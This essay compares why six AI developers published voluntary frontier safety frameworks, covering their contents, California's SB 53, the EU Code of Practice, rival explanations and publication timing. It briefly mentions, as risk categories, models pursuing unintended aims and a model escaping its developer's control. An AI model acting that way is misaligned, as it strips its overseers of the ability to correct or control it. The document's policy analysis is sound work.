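# Why AI developers adopted voluntary safety frameworks: a comparison of six companies

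## Six AI developers and the safety frameworks they published

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will test its models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if it finds that ability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have since published their own, several after AI companies made a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All six are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. When the first frameworks appeared, no law required a company to write one.

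The six companies' frameworks have different names, but their contents are much more similar. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework, and Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework.

### What a framework contains

A developer first chooses which dangers to track. All six track whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons and whether it could help with cyberattacks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also track whether a model could automate AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and xAI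 adds loss of control to the dangers all six track. As of December 2025, Meta tracked only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

For each danger, the developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. These thresholds create if-then commitments. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers a model that can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

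Thresholds are useful only if someone checks whether models have reached them, so most frameworks also describe which tests the developer will run and when (during training, before release or after release). Several also commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a less thorough test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The safeguards come in two main types. Some control how a model is used, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or restricting who has access to it. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's controls, so developers promise tighter security as models become more dangerous. Some frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. The remaining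 provisions, on governance, set out who makes decisions inside the company, who provides outside checks, and how the company will revise the document.

By METR's count, all six companies' frameworks included thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on use and conditions for halting a release. Five also included conditions for halting development, a promise to test models at full strength and a schedule for evaluations. xAI's had none of those three. METR counted only topics, though, and a company can cover a topic in very loose language. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The OpenAI example has this problem too, because OpenAI itself judges when it has sufficiently minimized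 a risk.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Frameworks stopped being purely voluntary in the United States in January 2026, when California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, began requiring every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. The requirement covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for weights, incident response and the risks of using a model internally. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

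SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, describes it as largely a transparency law. That seems right, because a company can still write a weak framework but must publish it and follow it. The penalty for breaking one's own framework is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eleven minutes of its revenue.

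The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter, and it does not list Meta.

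The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework and goes into more detail than California does. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Once a model is on the market, they must reassess the framework at least every twelve months. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

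Legislators in both places borrowed from the companies. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and said it was making them compulsory because reporting was uneven. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry schemes up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while bills close to existing industry practice had passed. The laws then influenced the companies. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from an advocacy group. A framework from 2023 or 2024 is therefore decent evidence of what a company chose to do, but one from 2026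 may show only that the company was complying with the law.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

All of these rules concern catastrophic risk, which the State of California defines with some precision. SB 53 covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

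- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

The single-incident condition in SB 53's definition excludes many harms. For example, the definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of teenagers in separate conversations, however large the total harm.

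Present-harm rules address harms of that sort. They deal with damage AI already does, such as chatbots that hurt minors, sexual deepfakes, and discriminatory decisions about jobs or loans. One example is California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It applies to companion chatbots, programs that keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. Their operators must have a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue the operator.

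The two kinds of rule are easier to separate in American law than in European law. CSIS points out that the EU's rules on advanced models also cover the risks of large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But most of the political fights over present-harm rules have been in the United States, where the distinction is clear enough to use.

These companies voluntarily adopted limits meant to prevent catastrophes that had not happened, while many of them resisted laws on harms that had. One might have expected the reverse, since no chatbot is known to have helped start a pandemic, but parents have sued OpenAI over the suicide of their teenage son. The pattern is puzzling because a company that only wanted to prevent harm would have reason to accept both kinds of limit, and one that only wanted to avoid cost and constraint would have reason to accept neither.

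### The six companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. It began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 after the largest initial public offering on record (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes limits on shareholders' control. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

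Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), and more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September. Anthropic also offers Claude to consumers, but it runs no social platform and does not release Claude's weights. It has never sold an advertisement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

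OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the best-known consumer chatbot, and subscriptions to it are a main source of the company's revenue. A nonprofit foundation controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026 and filed to go public in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). By then it had also started selling advertising, and MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that a stock listing would put pressure on the ad business to grow. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models private, though it released two smaller open-weight models in 2025.

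Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent, and has no separate shareholders. Its Gemini models earn money through cloud contracts and subscriptions, and indirectly through search, where Google runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. Google also offers Gemini as a mass-market chatbot and owns YouTube. It keeps Gemini's weights private but releases those of Gemma, a family of smaller models.

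Meta is a public company whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of the votes. It owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and profits from AI mostly by using it to rank posts and target ads. Its chatbot is built into those apps, which have billions of users, many of them teenagers. Meta also gave models away more freely than the other five companies. From 2023 it let outsiders download the weights of its main Llama models. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so a threshold that blocks release has different consequences for Meta.

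xAI, the maker of Grok, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in 2026. It sells subscriptions and access for developers. Grok is also built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter, where users can generate text and images and post them on the spot. xAI has released the weights of some older Grok models.

Microsoft, another public company, earns its AI revenue mostly from businesses, through its Azure cloud service and the Copilot assistants in its office software. It trains its own models but also resells other companies' models, including Anthropic's. Microsoft also offers a consumer version of Copilot and owns the professional network LinkedIn, but neither is as central to the company as Instagram is to Meta. It has released the weights of its small Phi models.

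### Why the differences matter

All six companies want to avoid blame for a disaster, and all want governments to consider them responsible. These shared motives may well help explain why all six have frameworks. They cannot explain why Anthropic had one in 2023 while others waited until 2025, because if the motives were equally present everywhere, the companies would have acted at the same time. Explaining the timing requires looking at how the companies differ, such as in who founded them, who their customers are, and which laws would cost them money.

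Three outcomes vary enough across the six companies to be worth comparing. The first is when a company first published a framework, and whether it did so before or after outside pressure began. The second is strictness, or how much the text binds the company. A precise threshold with a commitment to pause makes a framework stricter, while a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards based on what rivals do, makes it less strict. Any assessment of strictness needs a date because the frameworks keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 through version 3.4. The third outcome is how hard a company has fought rules on present harms, whether in its own name or through groups it funds.

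The six companies are a small sample and not fully independent of one another. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power, while Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and supplies computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also hard to isolate the effect of any one trait. Anthropic's founders talk constantly about catastrophe and its customers are mostly businesses, so either fact might explain any unusual behavior. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI and Microsoft helps separate these explanations, because OpenAI began with a similar mission but depends on a mass consumer product, while Microsoft sells mainly to businesses but has no founding mission about AI.

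## What each explanation predicts

Three explanations could account for the differences between the six companies. The mission belief explanation is that a company acts because its founders, leaders or staff think AI could be catastrophic. The competitive position explanation is that a company's commitments depend on its place in the market and on what it sells to whom. The regulatory exposure explanation is that a company acts according to how much existing or expected law would cost it.

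All three explanations are easy to fit to the facts afterwards. A company might publish a strict framework because its leaders fear AI, because its customers are banks that like cautious suppliers, or because its lobbyists want something to show a legislature considering a law. To be useful, an explanation has to predict which companies will publish early, which will write strict frameworks, and which will oppose rules on present harms. The evidence about a company's beliefs, market and legal risks also has to come from sources other than its framework. We already know that Anthropic published first, so no explanation deserves much credit for "predicting" that.

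### Mission belief

Companies that publish safety frameworks also talk a lot about safety, so counting that talk as evidence of belief would be circular. The evidence here therefore comes from before September 2023, when the first framework appeared.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Two Google executives from outside DeepMind, James Manyika and Marian Croak, also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But the center's director said it had asked many Meta employees to sign, Hit 96.7's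 *Top AI CEOs, experts raise risk of extinction from AI* reported.

Signing a single sentence requires no sacrifice, though, and the list does little more than separate Meta from the other companies. Founding decisions are better evidence because they can require one. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that rival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company organized around AI safety. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google in 2014. Meta and Microsoft have nothing comparable in their histories, and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

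xAI is harder to classify because its founder and the company may differ. Elon Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month moratorium on developing more advanced systems, as Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, recounted. The following month he warned on television of "a path to AI dystopia", according to Good Morning America. But he had incorporated xAI in the same month as the letter, and he did not endorse the extinction statement, as Pixel Envy's *A.I. Developers Say Their Product Creates a ‘Risk of Extinction’* pointed out. Two of xAI's other co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list of signatories. The list gives their xAI titles even though the company did not announce itself until July 2023, so they either signed late or had their titles updated. In any case, the fair entry for xAI is a worried founder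 and a company whose own beliefs are unknown.

Google DeepMind has a similar split. The laboratory has a long record of concern about catastrophe, but its parent, Alphabet, controls the money and the lobbying. If belief drives behavior, the laboratory's framework should be strict, while Google's position on present-harm rules should resemble that of any large advertising company. Signers also change employers. Mustafa Suleyman signed as head of a startup, Inflection AI, and took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI the following year, but his arrival did not give Microsoft a founding mission.

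If mission belief explains adoption, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have published before outside pressure began, and Meta and Microsoft should have waited for it. If a founder's belief is enough, xAI should have published within months of releasing its first model in November 2023. The companies with the strongest belief should also have the strictest frameworks. But belief in a coming catastrophe has no particular implications for issues such as teenagers' use of chatbots, so it should not predict which companies oppose rules on present harms.

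Retreats are a problem for this explanation because even a sincere believer might drop a pause commitment, reasoning that pausing alone would let a more reckless company take the lead. That reasoning may be right, but it could justify almost any behavior. To be testable, the explanation should at least predict that believers loosen their frameworks later and less than other companies do, and a believer loosening its framework while ahead should count as evidence against the explanation.

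Public statements from after 2023 deserve little weight either way. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

### Competitive position

Competitive position supports two opposite predictions about which companies will show restraint. A delay of a few months does less harm to a market leader when nobody else has an equally good product, so the leader should publish first and have the strictest framework. But a challenger may need to stand out from a better-known product, and safety is a decent selling point. In that case, a company that is behind should publish the strict early framework.

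In September 2023, OpenAI was the clear leader, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google were challengers. Meta had the best-known open-weight models, Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's technology, and xAI had not released a model. OpenAI would therefore publish first under the leader version, and Anthropic would under the challenger version.

Anthropic's early adoption of a framework fits the explanation that challengers use safety to stand out, but it fits mission belief just as well. Changes in the companies' positions are a better test. Anthropic was a small challenger in 2023 and has grown a great deal since. If challengers use safety to stand out, Anthropic's framework should have loosened once the company no longer needed to. If being ahead lets a company be more cautious, Anthropic's framework should have become stricter as the company rose, and OpenAI's should have become looser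 as its lead shrank.

Companies that sell mostly to businesses (Anthropic and Microsoft) have more to gain from a strict framework than companies that depend on consumers. A bank or hospital buying AI worries about reliability and legal trouble, and a published framework gives its purchasing department some reassurance, while a teenager choosing a chatbot is unlikely to read one. Companies that sell mostly to businesses also have less to lose from most rules on chatbots and deepfakes.

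Releasing open weights creates the opposite incentive. Meta built its AI strategy on giving models away, so a threshold that blocks release would disrupt its plans more than those of the other companies. We would therefore expect Meta to have published late and set thresholds that are hard to reach.

### Regulatory exposure

A company is exposed if a law would force it to change a product it already sells or pay for harm that product causes. For present harms, the number of children who use the product is the obvious indicator of exposure. The Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 59 percent had used ChatGPT, 23 percent Gemini, 20 percent Meta AI, 14 percent Microsoft Copilot and 3 percent Claude, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, which gave no figure for Grok. These numbers overstate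 some of the differences in legal risk, because 54 percent of teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork, which is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a chatbot posing as a friend.

Regulators' choices are another indicator. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI (FTC, 2025). The list includes four of the six companies compared here, counting Google DeepMind through Alphabet, but not Anthropic or Microsoft. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Still, the agency asked how the companies "monetize user engagement" and how they develop and approve characters, both of which are central to a consumer chatbot business.

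The survey and the orders help explain fights over present-harm rules from late 2025 onward, but they came too late to explain why a company published a framework in 2023 or 2024. A company's earlier legal history is more relevant to that decision. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of an earlier privacy order, and Google agreed to pay $170 million over children's data on YouTube. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million in 2022, before it became X and merged with xAI. Microsoft agreed to pay $20 million in 2023 over children's Xbox accounts. Federal and state governments began suing Google and Facebook on antitrust grounds in 2020, and in October 2023, 33 states sued Meta over harm to young users. State suits count as exposure only from the time they become likely, because they can't explain decisions made before then.

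| Company | Evidence of belief before September 2023 | Market standing in September 2023 | Main customers | Weights of main models | US teens who had used its chatbot, 2025 | FTC order, September 2025 | Federal privacy case before 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Strong | Challenger | Businesses | Closed | 3% | No | No |
| OpenAI | Strong at founding | Leader | Consumers | Closed | 59% | Yes | No |
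| Google DeepMind | Strong in the laboratory, mixed in the parent | Challenger | Both | Closed | 23% | Yes, to Alphabet | Yes, Google |
| Meta | Weak | Leader in open models only | Consumers and advertisers | Open | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Strong in the founder, unknown in the company | No model yet | Consumers | Some older models open | No figure | Yes | Only X, before the merger |
| Microsoft | Some executives, no founding mission | Reseller of OpenAI's models | Businesses | Closed, except small models | 14% | No | Yes |

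Exposure could lead a company to adopt a framework early, hoping to head off a law, or late, when a law is about to require one. In both cases, publication should follow the threat of legislation, and the framework should promise about as much as legislators seem likely to demand. Exposure makes a more specific prediction about rules on present harms. An exposed company could publish a framework for catastrophic risk and fight a rule on companion chatbots without contradicting itself, because the framework mostly restricts future models, while the rule restricts a product that earns money today.

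### Do safety practices keep regulation away?

A stronger claim about regulation is that companies' safety work itself pushes regulators toward standards that industry controls. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) called this "regulatory backburning", after fighting a wildfire with a controlled fire. The paper borrowed the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and methods that change future law. It argued that evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases can all change future law.

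For evaluations, the process is a loop. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has crossed a threshold, which makes if-then commitments look like a workable substitute for law. They also describe the science of testing as young, which makes binding rules look premature. Then they help fund research to improve that science, which makes the voluntary system look even more credible. Yew and Judge quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that the field's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

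Money is also a concern. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge compared such arrangements to those of credit-rating agencies, which had reason to be generous because the banks whose bonds they rated were paying them. They also noted that Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its new policy would not change current uses of Claude.

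Yew and Judge's argument is more about the effects of these practices than the motives behind them, and they did not claim that the practices are useless. A test could detect a dangerous model and also delay a law. Their best examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the strongest early evidence of belief, as well as from companies with much less. So their argument better explains why every company might want a framework than why some wanted one sooner.

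The main reply is that good law often grows out of voluntary practice. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations and the government later based its formal rules on them. On this view, one company writes a policy, others copy it, governments collect pledges, and legislators eventually codify what has worked instead of having to guess which rules are practical.

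Wildeford also argued that voluntary commitments can increase a company's legal risk. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for biological weapons risks, a developer that doesn't may find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. A company that wanted only to minimize its legal risk would have some reason to avoid creating such a norm.

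But Wildeford was not very optimistic about relying on voluntary promises, because companies can withdraw them whenever they like. He cited Google, which pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the pledge in 2025. Competitors also face a prisoner's dilemma. They may all prefer that everyone be careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others hold back.

A company's reaction to a bill that would make its framework binding can help distinguish these explanations only if the bill is demanding. California's SB 53 mostly required what large developers were already doing, so both a company trying to steer regulators and one that sincerely wanted regulation could have supported it. Support for a law that goes well beyond the company's own framework would be much better evidence of sincerity. Opposition to such a law is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a sincere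 company might also oppose a strict bill that is badly written.

### Two earlier voluntary programs

Other industries have tried voluntary safety programs, and researchers have measured what the members did afterwards. The chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The program contained more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it. But members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short. AI safety frameworks have much the same design.

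In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The companies in the program tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, and members improved too, but no faster than nonmembers. In some of the statistical models members improved more slowly, although the difference was no longer significant once the models controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that joined after 1990 looked broadly similar to the founding members.

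Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, later discussed three ways such programs go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may do little after joining (moral hazard), and outsiders may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing (free riding). The chemical industry eventually replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that programs work better when third parties check compliance and when activists or the threat of regulation can discipline members.

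The other program, Climate Challenge, is closer to the question of timing. American electric utilities and the Department of Energy ran it from 1995 to 2000, and the industry openly hoped that voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases would make regulation unnecessary. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 utilities. Sixty-two joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first modeled which utilities would join early, late or never, then used those predictions to estimate how belonging to each group affected carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

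Early joiners cut their emissions rate significantly more than nonparticipants. Late joiners did no better than nonparticipants, and participants as a whole showed no significant advantage. Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimate the relative reduction at 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all participants. The direction of this result seems more reliable than its size. In their worked example, an early joiner's rate falls from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour by 2000, a drop of about 70 percent, which is hard to believe for an ordinary utility. The 14.1 percent appears to be that drop divided by five years.

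The early joiners operated in states whose members of Congress voted for stricter environmental policy. They spent more on dealing with regulators, had already invested more in pollution controls, and were more likely to be among the biggest sellers in their state. Such companies may have had commercial as well as idealistic reasons to join, since they could benefit if rivals had to catch up. Earlier researchers had suspected some founders of Responsible Care of wanting this advantage.

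These studies give some reason, though not a very strong one, to expect early AI frameworks to have more substance than late ones, since King and Lenox found little difference between founders and later entrants. They also show why substance is poor evidence of motive. The utilities that made real cuts were under the most political pressure, and the industry had designed the program to avoid regulation. A strict early framework from a heavily regulated company would therefore fit the regulatory exposure explanation quite well.

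If AI followed the utilities' pattern, the first adopters in 2023 would have been large, prominent companies with a history of trouble with regulators, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. An early framework from a small company with little regulatory history is harder to explain that way. The comparison has limits, because utilities report their emissions, but nobody can measure as well how much catastrophic risk a framework removes.

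### The predictions compared

The table gives the main predictions. Competitive position has two rows because its two versions disagree about timing and strictness.

| Explanation | Who publishes first | Whose text is strict | Who fights present-harm rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission belief | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, before outside pressure | The same three, which also loosen last | No pattern by belief | Meta or Microsoft acts early, or a believer loosens its text while ahead |
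| Competitive position, if leaders can afford restraint | OpenAI | The market leader; Anthropic tightens as it rises | Companies that depend on consumers | A company loosens its text as it takes the lead |
| Competitive position, if challengers use safety to stand out | Anthropic | Challengers that sell to businesses; Anthropic loosens as it rises | Companies that depend on consumers | A challenger tightens its text after it takes the lead |
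| Regulatory exposure | Google, Meta and Microsoft, as legislation approaches | Nobody goes far beyond what the law is likely to require | Whichever companies a particular rule would hit | A little-exposed company acts first, or an exposed company backs a costly rule |

With only six companies, a convincing pattern could arise by chance. If the order of publication were random, the three companies with the strongest evidence of belief would still take the first three places one time in twenty. Those three also had some of the strongest closed models in 2023, so their publishing first would not show whether belief or market position explained the timing.

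Anthropic is the least helpful company for telling the explanations apart. It has business customers and few teenage users, so competitive position and regulatory exposure both predict that it will offer little resistance to rules on companion chatbots. Mission belief makes no prediction about those rules. OpenAI is more useful because its founding mission resembles Anthropic's but its chatbot has about twenty times as many teenage users. If OpenAI fights those rules much harder than Anthropic does, mission belief can't explain the difference.

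Competitive position and regulatory exposure are harder to tell apart on present harms, because the companies that depend on consumers are mostly the ones that laws on those harms would affect. The best test is to compare the predictions one rule at a time. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, so its competitive position suggests it would be relaxed about present-harm rules in general. But it also owns LinkedIn, which many employers use to recruit. If exposure is what matters, Microsoft should care little about a rule on companion chatbots and a good deal about one on discriminatory hiring.

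## Publication dates and the events around them

The simplest way to test the three explanations is to check whether each company published before or after outside pressure began. The table lists the six companies' first frameworks alongside the main requests and pledges.

| Date | First framework | Outside event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
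| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | |
| 27 October 2023 | | UK government publishes the safety policies it asked companies for |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI ("beta") | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul summit; sixteen companies promise frameworks |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | |
| February 2025 | Microsoft; xAI (draft) | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | | Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul |
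| 20 August 2025 | xAI (final) | |

Some of these documents were closer to being put into practice than others when they were published. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind (2024) called its first framework "exploratory" and set early 2025 as the target for putting it into practice. It published version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, one day after Meta published its first framework. Google DeepMind therefore published a framework almost nine months before Meta did, but its lead in putting one into practice may have been much smaller.

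### Requests before Seoul

All six companies had made a pledge before they published their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft made the White House commitments in July 2023, along with Amazon and Inflection AI. They promised to test models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Anthropic published its framework 60 days after making these commitments.

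The White House commitments included no promise to set capability thresholds or to plan for what to do when a model crossed one. They also can't explain why companies that made the same promises on the same day published frameworks at such different times. Anthropic published its framework two months later, while Meta and Microsoft took about a year and a half.

The UK government came closer to asking for a framework. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and suggested topics to cover, including "responsible capability scaling", which is roughly the idea behind a safety framework.

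Anthropic already had a policy before the summit and could use it to answer the government's request. OpenAI said it was developing one. Meta's response included a section on responsible capability scaling, which began with the company's "deep experience and commitment" in building AI responsibly. Meta didn't publish a framework for another fifteen months, so a direct government request was not enough to make it do so.

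OpenAI's publication date is harder to interpret. In the two months before it, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the Bletchley summit took place, OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman, and European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act. Any of these could explain why OpenAI wanted a safety document out by the end of the year. But in October, before most of them, OpenAI had announced a team to work on catastrophic risks and said that a policy was on the way. The board crisis therefore can't have been the original reason for the project, though it might have affected the timing or the text.

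Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where Google signed the pledge. Google almost certainly knew roughly what the pledge would say. Google DeepMind also borrowed vocabulary from the Bletchley discussions, describing the framework as "informed by the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling". So although the framework predates the pledge, it is a poor example of a company acting before outside pressure began.

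Of the remaining three companies, Anthropic and OpenAI published well before the Seoul pledge, and the third published just before it. Only Anthropic published before Bletchley.

### How much the Paris deadline explains

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

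Meta published its framework 258 days into the 265-day window, a week before the deadline at the Paris summit. Meta (2025) describes the framework as "in line with" the Seoul commitments and gives the month Meta signed them. Microsoft published its framework and xAI published its draft in the same month as Meta. If each of the three companies had picked a month at random from May 2024 to February 2025, the chance of all three picking February would have been about one in a thousand. The deadline is the best explanation for when they published.

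The threat of American legislation explains this timing less well. Governor Newsom had vetoed California's first major bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, so companies had less reason to publish in February 2025 to head off American law. European law is a better explanation, since the Code of Practice was then being drafted and was likely to require a framework, although it set no deadline in February.

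xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models that it had not begun to develop. It said it would publish a revised version within three months. The final version came on 20 August 2025, about three months late by xAI's own schedule and six months after the Paris summit. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4.

Musk had called for a moratorium on advanced AI before xAI had a model, yet the company took about fifteen months after releasing its first model to publish even a draft framework. This counts against the idea that a worried founder is enough for a company to adopt one. Bureaucracy is also a weak explanation for the delay, because xAI was far smaller than Microsoft, which finished on time.

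The deadline also had more effect on whether companies published frameworks than on what the frameworks contained. In March 2025, METR found that three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds, although thresholds were a central part of the pledge. xAI's draft had thresholds but no conditions for halting a release.

### The signatories that did not publish

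The pledge was not enough to make every company publish. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen by March 2025, when METR counted twelve frameworks and mentioned similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The remaining six signatories were:

- Inflection AI, an American startup
- Mistral AI, a French developer of mostly open-weight models
- the Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed research center in Abu Dhabi
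- Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax, all Chinese

American signatories were more likely than others to have published something by then. Counting IBM's and Samsung's documents, ten of the eleven American signatories had done so, compared with four of the nine based elsewhere. The American exception was Inflection, which had mostly stopped competing by the time of the Seoul summit because Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

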